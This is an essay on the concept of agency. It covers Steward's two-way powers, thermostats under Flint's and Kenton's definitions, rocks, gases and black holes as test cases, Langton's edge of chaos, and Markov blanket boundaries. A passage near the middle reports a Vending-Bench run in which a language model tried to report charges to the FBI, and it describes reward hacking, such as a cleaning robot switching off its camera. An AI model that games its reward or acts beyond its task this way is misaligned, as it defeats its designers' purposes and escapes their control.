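In the interview *Free Will* (Steward and Law 2023), Steward explains that to settle something is to make things go one way when they really could have gone another. The cup on her desk can't do this. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she restricts agency to things with *two-way powers*, which are powers a thing can either exercise or refrain from exercising. Sugar dropped in hot tea has no such power, because it can't refrain from dissolving. The restriction excludes plants as well as cups.

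None of this requires sophisticated thought. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across the ground. A child then ties strings to its legs and moves them in exactly the same way. The spider moves its legs in the first case but not in the second, and we can see this without knowing whether spiders have beliefs. Steward also thinks that people who scratch an itch absent-mindedly or fiddle with their jewellery are acting, even if they don't intend to do what they are doing.

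In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) had already used evidence about infants to defend the separation of agency from belief. In one experiment she describes, seven-month-olds watched a large, brightly coloured object move towards another and stop short of it. The second object then started to move. The infants looked at this for longer than at a version in which the objects touched, which suggests that it surprised them. When people replaced the objects, the difference disappeared. Infants of this age apparently expect objects, but not people, to need a push before they move.

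In another experiment, twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large one. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it took the direct route, as though they expected it to reach its goal efficiently. The psychologists who proposed this interpretation think infants can form this expectation without ascribing mental states to the circle. Children begin to understand beliefs later, from the second year of life onwards.

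The evidence supports Steward's claim that we can think about agents without thinking about beliefs. It gives less support to her claim that agents are centres of subjectivity, because infants' earliest notion of an agent seems to apply to a circle on a screen. Steward could answer that her four features belong to the mature concept, and that children gradually learn to exclude false candidates. Robots may look like agents at first, but older children and adults come to suppose that whatever guides a robot requires no subjective perspective. This describes how people classify robots, but they could be wrong about what a robot would need in order to act.

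In 2009 she could also point out that robots were bad at getting round obstacles, which made it hard to tell what they were aiming at. By 2022 her example of something we perhaps needn't regard as an agent was a self-driving car. Self-driving cars get round obstacles quite well, so the case against counting them as agents has to depend on subjectivity or settling.

### Does a paramecium swim?

Steward suggests two reasons to doubt that it is right to say a paramecium beats its cilia. A single cell may be unable to support any real mentality, and its movements may be too mechanical. Research from the 1920s and 1930s found that the direction a paramecium moves in depends on fairly few factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If such factors fix every movement, the paramecium has nothing left to settle, and it is no more the agent of its movements than an unconscious person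 is the agent of hers as she falls from a building. A cow wandering across a field is different, because it could have taken a slightly different path at a slightly different time.

The second reason has little to do with subjectivity. Steward holds that agency is incompatible with *determinism*, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future (Buckareff 2013, in a review of *A Metaphysics for Freedom*). On her account, if determinism is true, cows and people aren't agents either. She argues that because agents exist, determinism is false.

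For Steward, unpredictable movement wouldn't be enough to make the paramecium an agent. The gut bacterium *E. coli* changes direction at partly random moments, so we couldn't predict its exact path even if we knew every fact about the water. But Steward requires that what an agent settles is neither determined nor a matter of chance, and she acknowledges that this requirement needs metaphysical support. In her book she argues that a whole animal can influence the processes in its own brain, a picture Buckareff calls quite controversial. Someone who rejects it can still distinguish cows from paramecia, but only by degree, for instance by how many things affect their movements.

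Frankfurt's spider is also a problem for the requirement of subjectivity. If we can tell that the spider moves its own legs without knowing whether it has beliefs, we can presumably also tell without knowing whether it feels anything. We can draw the same distinction between moving and being moved for a paramecium, which might swim across a dish or be carried along the same path when an experimenter stirs the water. Steward would count only the spider as a real agent, even though the distinction applies to both.

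The two philosophers disagree less about some readings of "internal perspective" than about others:

| Reading | Burge: does an agent need it? | Steward: does an agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | In effect yes, since something in the organism has to coordinate the whole | Yes |
| Internal model | Only in the thin sense of sensing and responding, without representation | Yes, in the form of simple states like wanting and perceiving, but not beliefs |
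| Point of view | No experience is necessary, although an action can succeed or fail by natural standards | Yes, at least a minimal one |

The last row separates two parts of the strongest reading, that things can be good or bad for a creature and that there is something it is like to be that creature. The first can be true of a paramecium even if the second isn't, because eating helps it and a failed attempt to eat doesn't. Burge accepts norms of this sort but denies that the creature has to be aware of them.

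If we agree that the paramecium acts, it counts against the view that agents need experiences or representations, but not against edbs, because the paramecium's interior varies a good deal and affects what it does. Refuting edbs on this point would require an example of an agent with no interior at all, and neither Burge nor Fulda offers one.

### A thermostat under two definitions

The other denial concerns the boundary. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. This definition covers much of what people mean when they say that an agent pursues a goal, though Flint is defining optimisation, not agency.

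Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees controls the heater in a room, and it is 5 degrees outside. Let $T$ be the temperature of the room and $t$ the time in hours. The room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the street, and the heater adds 6 degrees an hour when it is on:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1\,(T - 5) + u, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 6 & \text{if } T < 20 \\ 0 & \text{if } T \geq 20 \end{cases}$$

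If someone opens a window and the room drops to 14 degrees, it starts to warm at 5.1 degrees an hour once the window is shut, and gets back to 20 in about an hour and a quarter. If the room starts at 30 degrees, the heater stays off and the room cools to 20 in about five hours. The target set is the temperatures close to 20, and the basin includes any temperature a room is likely to have. The room and its thermostat are therefore an optimising system in suitable weather. When it is 30 degrees outside, the thermostat can't cool the room, which ends up at 30.

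Flint's definition applies to the room and the thermostat together. It doesn't require a boundary between the part that optimises and the part being optimised, although some systems have one. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also meets the definition. Flint adds that some systems' targets are easier to change than others, which partly distinguishes the thermostat from the marble. We can change the thermostat's target by turning a dial, but we would have to reshape the bowl to change the marble's.

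Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a stricter test. For them, agents are systems that would adapt their *policy*, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions affected the world in a different way. Let $m$ be the way actions lead to outcomes, and $\pi_m$ the policy the system has when $m$ holds. A system passes if, for some other way $m'$ in which its actions could lead to outcomes,

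$$\pi_{m'} \neq \pi_{m}$$

because of the change in what its actions would bring about. A mouse that turns right to get cheese passes if it would learn to turn left should turning right start to take it away from the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a thermostat. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room whenever it is on. The thermostat's policy of switching the heater on below 20 degrees doesn't change. In the example above, a room at 14 degrees would now get colder by 6.9 degrees an hour, and the thermostat would leave the heater on. It is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to do the opposite. The thermostat *together with the process that designed it* does adapt, and so passes the test.

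The definitions disagree about the thermostat, but neither requires it to maintain itself. Flint's requires it to last long enough for the room to reach its target temperature, which is persistence in the weak sense, and a plastic case provides that. An engineer could make the thermostat pass the stricter test by adding a circuit that checks whether the room gets warmer when the heater is on and reverses the rule if it doesn't. The thermostat would then adapt to the rewiring, but it would still depend on the engineer for repairs.

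Reaching a goal can even require a system to destroy itself. A heat-seeking missile can reach its target from many starting points and corrects its course when the target turns, then explodes. If pursuing a goal in this way is enough for agency, an agent doesn't need a boundary that it maintains itself. An enactivist will object that the missile's goal belongs to the people who launched it. But one can accept this objection, which concerns who sets the goal, without thinking that an agent has to maintain its own boundary.

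Both definitions still presuppose a division of the world. To apply the stricter test, for example, one has to decide which variable is the system's action. That choice draws a kind of boundary, but the system doesn't have to maintain it.

### Programs that people keep running

A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a content-recommendation system that has a target but no drive to preserve itself. edbs agreed that such a system could be dangerous but counted it as a tool, like other programs that depend on humans.

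The participant had already suggested in answer that an agent could persist for reasons unrelated to its own efforts, and that we may rarely meet such agents only because, until recently, nobody was there to keep them going. In nature, whatever fails to maintain itself soon disappears, so nearly all the agents we find will be self-maintaining, even if agency doesn't require it. This is a good explanation of why the two features go together, and edbs's reply doesn't address it. Calling a program a tool describes its relation to its users, and something can be useful to others and still act, as a sheepdog does.

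In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) assess large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, by the three enactive conditions. A language model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions with people. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is a kind of talking library, not an autonomous agent.

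The third failure is the least well established, because developers can run a model in a loop so that it keeps acting without new requests from a person. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business this way, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee over many simulated months. Some models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but all had runs that went badly wrong. In one run, the model decided that it had closed the business, and when it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI.

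These systems pursued a goal for a long time without producing or repairing any of their own parts. The simulation ended if a model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row, so in a sense each model had to keep itself going. But the researchers wrote that rule and could have removed it without changing how the models ordered drinks.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that systems like these still lack any motivation of their own. In a living thing, small-scale random fluctuations help produce its behavior, whereas a digital computer works only because its circuits suppress them. Kiefer sees *reward hacking* as a symptom of this missing motivation. In reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, like a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it registers no mess.

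This may explain why such systems don't care about anything, but it is a weaker reason to deny that they act. Kiefer takes agency to be the capacity to originate change and thinks it roughly coincides with life, defined so broadly that a growing fire is a pure example. By that standard, a fire is a better candidate for agency than a program that runs a shop.

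## Does a rock lack an interior, and a gas a boundary?

The claim that agents need two separate features, a boundary and an interior, began with a comparison of a cubic metre of rock and a cubic metre of air. According to edbs, the rock has a boundary but no interior, and the air is the reverse. If the rock does have an interior, or the air a boundary, the comparison gives us less reason to think that both features matter.

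### The rock as all blanket

In the discussion of owencb's *Decomposing Agency*, edbs argues that the rock has no interior. Pressing lightly on the rock moves the atoms at its surface, so these atoms belong to the blanket. They are rigidly connected to the atoms behind them, so every layer of the rock moves too. The whole rock therefore acts as a single set of sensory states. It also presses back as a whole, which makes it a single set of active states and leaves no part of it to count as internal.

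The reader who asked about black holes objected that we can still draw a Markov blanket around the rock's surface. If we know exactly what the surface is doing, knowing about the hand tells us nothing more about the middle, which is all a Markov blanket requires. The reader guessed that edbs meant instead that the state of the rock's inside corresponds one-to-one with the forces on its outside.

Both can be right, because a surface can separate the inside from the outside while also determining what the inside does. A small model shows how this works.

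### A model with springs

Imagine three beads in a row. One is outside the object, one is its surface and one is its inside, and $e$, $b$ and $i$ are their distances from their resting positions. A spring of stiffness $k$ connects the outside bead to the surface bead, and another of the same stiffness connects the surface bead to the inside bead. Each bead also has a spring of stiffness 1 that pulls it back to its own resting position. The springs store the energy

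$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}k\left[(e-b)^2 + (b-i)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^2 + b^2 + i^2\right)$$

Heat keeps the beads jiggling. In units where the temperature is 1, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to $\exp(-E)$, so arrangements that stretch the springs a lot are rare. A stiffness of 0 means the beads don't affect each other, like the molecules of an ideal gas. A stiffness of 1 stands for something soft, and 100 for something like a rock.

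No term in the energy contains both $e$ and $i$. With $b$ fixed, the probability therefore splits into one factor for the outside and one for the inside:

$$p(e,i \mid b) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}k(e-b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\right]\,\exp\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}k(b-i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}i^2\right]$$

The surface is therefore an exact Markov blanket whatever the stiffness. To find out how much the inside can still vary, we rearrange the terms that contain $i$:

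$$\tfrac{1}{2}k(b-i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}i^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+k)\left(i - \frac{k}{1+k}\,b\right)^2 + \text{a term without } i$$

This describes a bell curve with variance $1/(1+k)$. The stiffer the springs, the more closely the inside follows the surface.

If we don't know where the surface is, the outside does carry information about the inside. The coefficients of the energy form the matrix

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1+k & -k & 0 \\ -k & 1+2k & -k \\ 0 & -k & 1+k \end{pmatrix}$$

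Its inverse contains the variances and covariances of the three beads. Dividing the covariance of $e$ and $i$ by their variance, which is the same for both, gives their correlation $\rho$, and from this we get the mutual information:

$$\rho = \frac{k^2}{k^2+3k+1}, \qquad I(e;i) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

| Stiffness $k$ | Correlation of inside and outside | Information they share | Information they share, given the surface | Variance of the inside, given the surface |
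|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 nats | 0 nats | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 nats | 0 nats | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.43 nats | 0 nats | 0.01 |

All three, including the one that stands for the gas, pass the blanket test at a single moment, so the reader was right that the rock's surface can be a blanket. But rigidity does leave the inside very little freedom, as edbs said. If the surface of the stiff object is at 1, its inside is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2.

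Only an infinitely stiff rock would be all blanket. At any finite stiffness, the inside can still vary when the surface is fixed, and the amount of uncertainty in bits depends on how finely we measure. If we record positions to the nearest 0.01, the inside of the unconnected object has about 8.7 bits of uncertainty once we know the surface, and the inside of the object with a stiffness of 100 has about 5.4 bits. The uncertainty shrinks as stiffness increases, but there is no obvious point at which we should say that the inside has stopped being an interior.

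*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* argues almost the opposite about rocks, that they are too independent of their surroundings. It considers defining agents as things whose exchange of information with the world falls between a lower limit, which excludes rocks, and an upper limit, which excludes pure noise. In the model, though, the stiff object shares the most information with the outside and the unconnected one shares none. The proposal makes more sense if the limits apply to the rate at which new information goes in and out. An untouched rock takes in little new information, whereas a person is constantly looking, listening and talking.

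### Heat and magnetism in a rock

The model represents the whole inside with only one number. This works for a push, which moves the inside as a block, but other influences travel through rock quite differently.

Heat, for example, spreads through granite with a diffusivity of about $10^{-6}$ square metres per second, and the time it takes to travel a distance $L$ is roughly $L^2$ divided by this number. It therefore takes about 250,000 seconds, or nearly three days, to travel the half metre from the surface of the cubic metre to its centre. On a hot afternoon, the middle of the rock may still be cool from earlier in the week, and a thermometer on the surface won't show this. So edbs's claim that information put into the surface carries through to the middle is roughly true of a slow push but false of heat.

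Heat also complicates the reader's objection. The rock warms slowly, so the current temperature of its surface isn't an exact blanket, and the same was true of the slow-cooling wall.

Some rocks store information for millions of years. When lava cools, tiny grains of magnetic minerals in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field and can keep that direction. Geologists used these records to show that the field has repeatedly reversed. Such a rock carries information about the world outside it but doesn't use it to do anything, so it has no internal model.

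### Degrees of freedom and entropy

edbs's more general reason why rocks lack an interior is that holding information requires room to vary. Crystals "do not have many internal degrees of freedom", edbs writes, whereas a gas has about as many as possible. A *degree of freedom* is an independent way in which something can vary, and there are several ways of counting them.

Atoms in crystals and gases can all move in three directions, but an atom in a crystal has more ways to store energy. An atom of a gas such as argon stores energy only in its motion, with one energy term for each direction. An atom in a crystal also stores energy when it moves away from its usual place and stretches the bonds around it, which adds three more terms. At high enough temperatures, each term holds the same amount of energy on average, so a crystal should take twice as much heat per atom to warm by one degree.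 Copper needs about 24 joules per mole and argon, at constant volume, about 12.5. Quartz needs only about 15 per mole of atoms at room temperature, because quantum mechanics prevents its stiffest vibrations from taking up much energy.

Entropy matches edbs's idea better, because it measures how many states a thing might be in. Standard tables give these values at 25 degrees and ordinary pressure, converted here to a mole of atoms:

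| Substance | Entropy (joules per kelvin per mole of atoms) | Bits per atom |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Quartz | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| Copper | 33.2 | 5.8 |
| Mercury (liquid) | 75.9 | 13.2 |
| Argon (gas) | 154.8 | 26.9 |

Measured per atom, edbs's ranking is correct. Specifying the state of an argon atom takes about eleven times as many bits as specifying that of an atom in quartz, mostly because the argon atom could be anywhere in its container. An atom in liquid mercury falls in between.

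But edbs compares equal volumes, and a cubic metre of rock contains far more atoms than a cubic metre of air. A cubic metre of quartz has about $8 \times 10^{28}$ atoms and an entropy of about 1.8 million joules per kelvin, compared with about 8,000 for air. By this measure, the rock has more than 200 times as much going on inside it as the air. Knowing what the surface atoms are doing hardly reduces the rock's entropy, since only about one atom in a billion is at the surface.

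The rock therefore has an interior in the weakest sense, with a very large number of possible internal states. Nearly all of this variety comes from atoms vibrating around their usual positions, and any particular pattern of vibration disappears too quickly to serve as a memory. The magnetic grains have much less entropy but retain what they record. An argument for excluding rocks because of what they lack inside should therefore depend on what the internal states do, not on how many there are. Babcock and McShea, for example, ask whether some parts of a thing control others.

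### Air, a balloon and the Sun

The air passes the blanket test at a single moment, but only trivially. The positions of molecules in an ideal gas are independent of one another, so the molecules on either side of any imaginary surface are independent, and they would be without the surface too. Friston and colleagues note in a footnote that if two sets of paths were independent outright, and not just independent given a blanket, they would belong to two separate systems.

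Each bead in the model has a spring that pulls it back to its resting position, but a molecule in open air has no spring and drifts away over time. The distance it typically covers in any one direction after a time $t$ is $\sqrt{2Dt}$, where $D$ is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ square metres per second for air. After one second, the edge of the cubic metre has blurred by about 6 millimetres, and a molecule takes about an hour and three-quarters to drift half a metre. So edbs exaggerates a little in saying that the air disperses immediately, at least in a room without draughts, but nothing stops the air from dispersing.

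A gas can keep a boundary if something contains it. A balloon's rubber lasts for days, and for any given state of the rubber, the molecules inside can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. The balloon even passes edbs's test of cutting the surface. A cut usually kills an animal but leaves a rock much as it was. When we cut a balloon, it bursts and the gas mixes with the air in the room. Like the flask of tea, the balloon seems to have a persistent boundary and an interior, yet nobody thinks it is an agent.

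edbs could answer that a balloon doesn't maintain its own boundary. It leaks, and it does nothing about the leak. The Sun is harder to exclude this way. It is a ball of hot, electrically charged gas without any container, and its own gravity has held it together for more than four billion years. It also corrects some disturbances. If its core contracts slightly, the core heats up, fusion speeds up and the extra pressure pushes the core outwards again. Its boundary lasts because of what it does, and there is plenty of variation inside. If the Sun isn't an agent, then even a self-maintained boundary and an interior in the weakest sense are not enough together.

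These examples also limit what we can learn from the air. This cubic metre of air lacks a boundary because it is too small to hold itself together and nothing else holds it together, not because it is a gas.

### Must agents be liquid?

edbs draws a broader conclusion from the rock and the air. An agent can't be a crystal, because a crystal is too rigid, and it can't be a gas, because a gas doesn't cohere. Agents therefore "want to be liquid", and edbs suggests that this is why living things always use water.

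This is doubtful as a claim about materials. Trees and beetles depend on their solid parts as well as on water, and a computer chip is a crystal of silicon. But edbs says agents have to be flexible only in the respects in which they act. Another reader asked whether an agent in a computer would be an exception, and edbs answered that it would be liquid too, but in the software and not in the chip. So the claim is about how a system's states change. Friston's simulated soup fits this, since it was most lifelike at settings between those that made it behave like a gas and those that froze it into something like a crystal.

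Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, had already proposed a more precise version. He wanted to know when a physical system can store, transmit and modify information, which it must do to compute. He studied *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells, like the row LuValle and colleagues used. A fixed table gives each cell's next state for every combination of its own and its neighbours' current states.

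Langton picked one state as the quiet state and defined $\lambda$ as the fraction of entries in the table that lead to any other state. With four states, $\lambda$ runs from 0, where every cell goes quiet, to 0.75, where all four states are equally common in the table. He started a ring of 128 cells in a random pattern, gradually raised $\lambda$ and recorded how long the cells took to settle into their typical behaviour.

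| $\lambda$ | What the cells settle into | Steps before they settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Repeating patterns | About 60 |
| 0.45 | Repeating patterns, some of them moving | Almost 1,000 |
| 0.50 | Repeating patterns | About 12,000 |
| 0.65 | Chaos | About 10 |
| 0.75 | Chaos | 1 |

At low values, everything dies out or repeats within a few steps, and at high values the cells become random almost at once. In between, the cells take a very long time to settle. At 0.45, some patterns travel around the ring and collide with others, and one of them took 14,848 steps to return to its exact starting position. Langton thought moving patterns like these could carry information, stationary ones could store it, and collisions could change it.

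Langton also measured mutual information in about 10,000 runs on two-dimensional grids. The information a cell's state provides about its next state was close to zero on the ordered side, jumped where chaos began and then slowly declined. His explanation closely resembles edbs's comparison. If two cells are too strongly correlated, one just mimics the other, as the inside bead mimics the surface when the springs are stiff. If they are too weakly correlated, each responds unpredictably to the other, and neither can send a signal.

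This supports edbs's idea that an agent needs some connection between its parts but not too much. It doesn't quite support the claim that agents are liquid, because Langton located computation at the *transition* between solid and fluid behaviour. The fluid side is chaotic, and he compares its far end to a hot gas. He leaves open whether it divides further into liquids and gases. Either way, a glass of water at room temperature is not at a transition, since it is neither freezing nor boiling.

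Langton also suggested that life began near such a transition. Conditions in nature don't stay there for long, so early living systems would have had to learn to keep themselves between too much order and too much chaos by sensing and responding to their surroundings. This would connect the right kind of interior to self-maintenance. But he calls the whole interpretation "only a conjecture", and we can't learn how cells stay alive from cellular automata that never die.

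### Testing the edge of chaos

Langton's surveys showed how the cells behaved on average, but didn't test whether they could do anything useful. The physicist Norman Packard tried to find out by evolving tables to decide whether a row of zeros and ones started with more ones than zeros. Every cell should end up as a one if it did, and as a zero if it didn't. This is difficult because each cell responds only to its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, while the answer depends on the whole row. Packard's program repeatedly discarded the worst tables and recombined the better ones. After 100 generations, the surviving tables were clustered around $\lambda$ values of about 0.23 and 0.83, close to the transitions between order and chaos.

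Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could. They ran the evolution 30 times with 100 tables each, testing every table on 300 starting patterns per generation. None of the final tables was near Packard's two values, and all of them lay much closer to 0.5, in what was supposed to be the chaotic region.

Mitchell and colleagues explain why we should expect this. The task is symmetric between zeros and ones. If a table has more entries leading to zero than to one, then in some rows with a majority of ones it will reduce the number of ones when it should increase it. A table that does well should therefore have about as many entries of each kind, and a $\lambda$ close to 0.5. A rule that three other researchers had designed by hand has a $\lambda$ of exactly 0.5 and classified about 98 per cent of the test patterns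 correctly, against 95 per cent for the best evolved table. The hand-designed rule's behaviour isn't chaotic. The number $\lambda$ predicts how a typical table behaves, so it may not predict the behaviour of tables that perform a difficult task, which aren't typical.

Mitchell and colleagues stress that they haven't disproved a connection between computation and such transitions. They showed that the best experimental support for it didn't hold up, and that "complex computation" and "edge of chaos" needed better definitions. They also point out that behaviour that looks random may contain structure visible only through the right filter. This is a problem for edbs too, because whether a system looks like a gas or a liquid may depend on which of its variables we measure.

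Research on living tissue has focused largely on the brain. Suppose that each active nerve cell sets off $\sigma$ others on average. If $\sigma$ is less than 1, a burst of activity that starts with one cell involves $1/(1-\sigma)$ cells on average, which is 2 cells if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.99. If $\sigma$ is greater than 1, some bursts spread through the whole tissue. At exactly 1, the *critical point*, bursts of all sizes occur, and their frequency falls off with size according to a power law. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported roughly this pattern in rat cortex kept alive in a dish. The evidence is suggestive, but processes far from a critical point can produce power laws too. Even if healthy brains do operate near a critical point, that wouldn't show that every agent has to, since a bacterium, for example, has no brain.

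### The black hole test

The reader who objected to edbs's account of the rock tests every definition of agency by asking whether it would make a black hole an agent. Black holes are a useful test because they tend to meet the definitions, and the reader mentions those based on optimisation and on compression. For example, a black hole can fit Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system. Gas circling a black hole loses energy through friction and spirals inwards from a wide range of starting points, so the black hole and its surroundings move towards a small set of outcomes despite disturbances.

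A black hole also does well on edbs's two requirements. Its boundary is the *event horizon*, the surface from within which nothing, not even light, can escape. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes slowly evaporate, but one with the mass of the Sun would last for about $10^{67}$ years. Once a black hole has settled down, its horizon depends only on its mass, spin and electric charge. Very different things could have fallen in and produced the same horizon, so the surface seems to leave much about the interior undetermined.

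The physics of black holes is strange enough that even this isn't certain. In nats, the entropy of a black hole is

$$S = \frac{A}{4\,\ell_P^2}$$

where $A$ is the area of the horizon and $\ell_P$ is the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun this is about $10^{77}$ nats, vastly more than the entropy of the Sun itself. But it grows with the *area* of the black hole and not with its volume. Some physicists infer that all the information about a black hole is in its surface. If they are right, a black hole is all blanket in a more literal sense than any rock.

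Stricter definitions exclude black holes more easily. In Friston's 2022 theory, a black hole counts as inert because its inside can't affect anything outside. Its gravity pulls on nearby stars, but the pull is the same whatever happens behind the horizon. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, it should score about zero, like the rock, since it doesn't need correct information about its surroundings to last. It also fails Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement of norms, because nothing that happens to it counts as a failure by its own standards.

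edbs accepts that a black hole might be an agent, while calling the idea pure speculation. In edbs's view, it could be one that takes only *internal* actions. Most things flexible enough to change inside need protection from their surroundings, but a black hole is so powerful that it doesn't. It is hard to see what makes these internal changes actions, though. The gas in a balloon also moves about without affecting anything outside, and we wouldn't call that acting.

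edbs compares the black hole to the universe as a whole, which might be an agent in the same sense because it minimises free energy, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. This runs together two quantities with similar names. The second law is about heat and disorder, while Friston's free energy depends on how well a system's internal states match what lies outside it. Nothing lies outside the universe, so there is nothing for its internal states to match and nothing for a blanket to separate them from. If the universe is an agent anyway, then an agent doesn't need a boundary.

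## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the observer?

The universe has nothing outside it, but any smaller thing we might call an agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. For living things, this boundary is hard to draw. A grasshopper hops, eats, breathes and sheds its skin, so it isn't in the same place or made of exactly the same atoms from one week to the next. If it has a persistent boundary, that boundary can't be a fixed region of space or a fixed set of particles.

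### The grasshopper's two squares

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that Markov blankets can't handle this. Suppose we model the world with one variable for the contents of each small region at each moment, and look for a set of these variables that separates the agent from everything else.

Suppose a grasshopper is on square 5 in a row of nine. If a shadow falls on it, it jumps to square 2, and otherwise it jumps to square 8. Just after the jump, a blanket around square 2 misses the grasshopper if there was no shadow, and a blanket around both squares always includes an empty one. So no blanket contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else in both cases. We could draw one if the grasshopper always took the same route, but we expect agents to respond to their surroundings.

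Looking to see which way the grasshopper jumped doesn't help us find its boundary. A blanket describes the probabilities in a model before we learn the variables' values. Once we know every value, we have nothing left to learn about any variable, so any set of variables counts as a blanket. Demski considers a model with a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes, but whoever builds that model has already picked out the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

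John Wentworth, another writer on LessWrong, replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that makes the two sides independent, including one that we calculate from the variables in the model. One such quantity is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, which we calculate from square 2 if there was a shadow and from square 8 if there wasn't. Demski accepted the point and at first marked his post as no longer endorsed. He later narrowed the claim instead, to blankets that have to fit neatly into a causal model.

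Wentworth then raised a difficulty for his own reply. We need a rule for finding the skin before we can calculate its temperature, so the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski answered that we can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That is true, but it assumes we already have the concept of skin. We don't yet have that concept if we start with a list of particles and want to discover which ones make up an agent.

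Wentworth's broader notion also has a drawback. In a causal model, we can ask what would happen if we changed a variable. It is less clear what it means to change a quantity like skin temperature, since many arrangements of particles give the same temperature. Demski suspects that we need causal properties of this sort to talk about an agent's inputs and outputs. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records an exchange from before he changed his mind, in which he said that he knew of no framework that worked but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

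### The candle flame

A flame replaces its matter much faster than a grasshopper does. Friston argued in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leave its surface so quickly that they destroy any pattern of interactions almost at once. Yet a candle flame in still air keeps its shape for hours, and we can easily point to it.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead call it a misconception that flames have no Markov blankets, and they think it comes from assuming that a blanket has to stay with the same matter. They place the boundary of a flame burning along a fuse at the point where the fuse reaches its ignition temperature. This point moves, so different parts of the fuse are at the boundary at different times.

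The flame on a fuse moves along the fuse, while a candle flame stays in place as wax vapour and air move through it. But an observer moving with the burning point would see fresh fuse arrive on one side and ash leave on the other. So the fuse is a fair test of whether a boundary can outlast the matter in it, although it leaves out the swirling gas that makes a candle flicker.

If boundaries can move, there are far too many of them. Every variable has a blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows rapidly with the size of the system. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the blanket that gives the simplest description of the whole system, a criterion that isn't part of the free energy principle.

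### Labels that change over time

Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen at points along a fuse. At each moment, it labels each element as environment, boundary or inside. Three groups of hidden quantities, $e$, $b$ and $i$, summarise what the elements with each label are doing. The summaries at the next moment, marked with a dash, depend on the present ones:

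$$\begin{pmatrix} e' \\ b' \\ i' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ee} & A_{eb} & 0 \\ A_{be} & A_{bb} & A_{bi} \\ 0 & A_{ib} & A_{ii} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e \\ b \\ i \end{pmatrix} + \text{constants} + \text{noise}$$

The two zeros make this a blanket because they stop the environment and the inside from affecting each other directly. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary for its current label. An element can change its label, but to go from environment to inside it must first become part of the boundary, as a sugar molecule must cross a cell's membrane to enter the cell.

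The algorithm has to infer the labels, the summaries and the strengths in the matrix. It alternates between finding the labels that best fit its current summaries and finding the summaries that best fit its current labels, and adjusts the strengths as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which improves with a closer fit and worsens with added complexity.

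| System | What the algorithm labels as the object | What it labels as the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | The moving balls, on either side | Balls in the middle of a collision |
| Newton's cradle, second most common result | The moving balls on one side only | The balls hanging still |
| Burning fuse | The burning zone | The front and back of that zone |
| Lorenz attractor | A moving point while it circles on the left | The same point while it crosses over |

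Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which a ball swings into a row of hanging balls and knocks one out at the other end. An older method with fixed labels always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm finds two sensible ways to divide the toy. It can be one moving thing that disappears on the left and reappears on the right, or two things that affect each other through the balls between them.

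For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead measured 200 simulated flames at 200 points and 800 moments. The labels followed the flames along the fuse, and when a flame went out, its label disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these runs scored worse. Oddly, the summary of the inside mostly tracked how much heat the flame gave off, while its position appeared in the summary of the environment.

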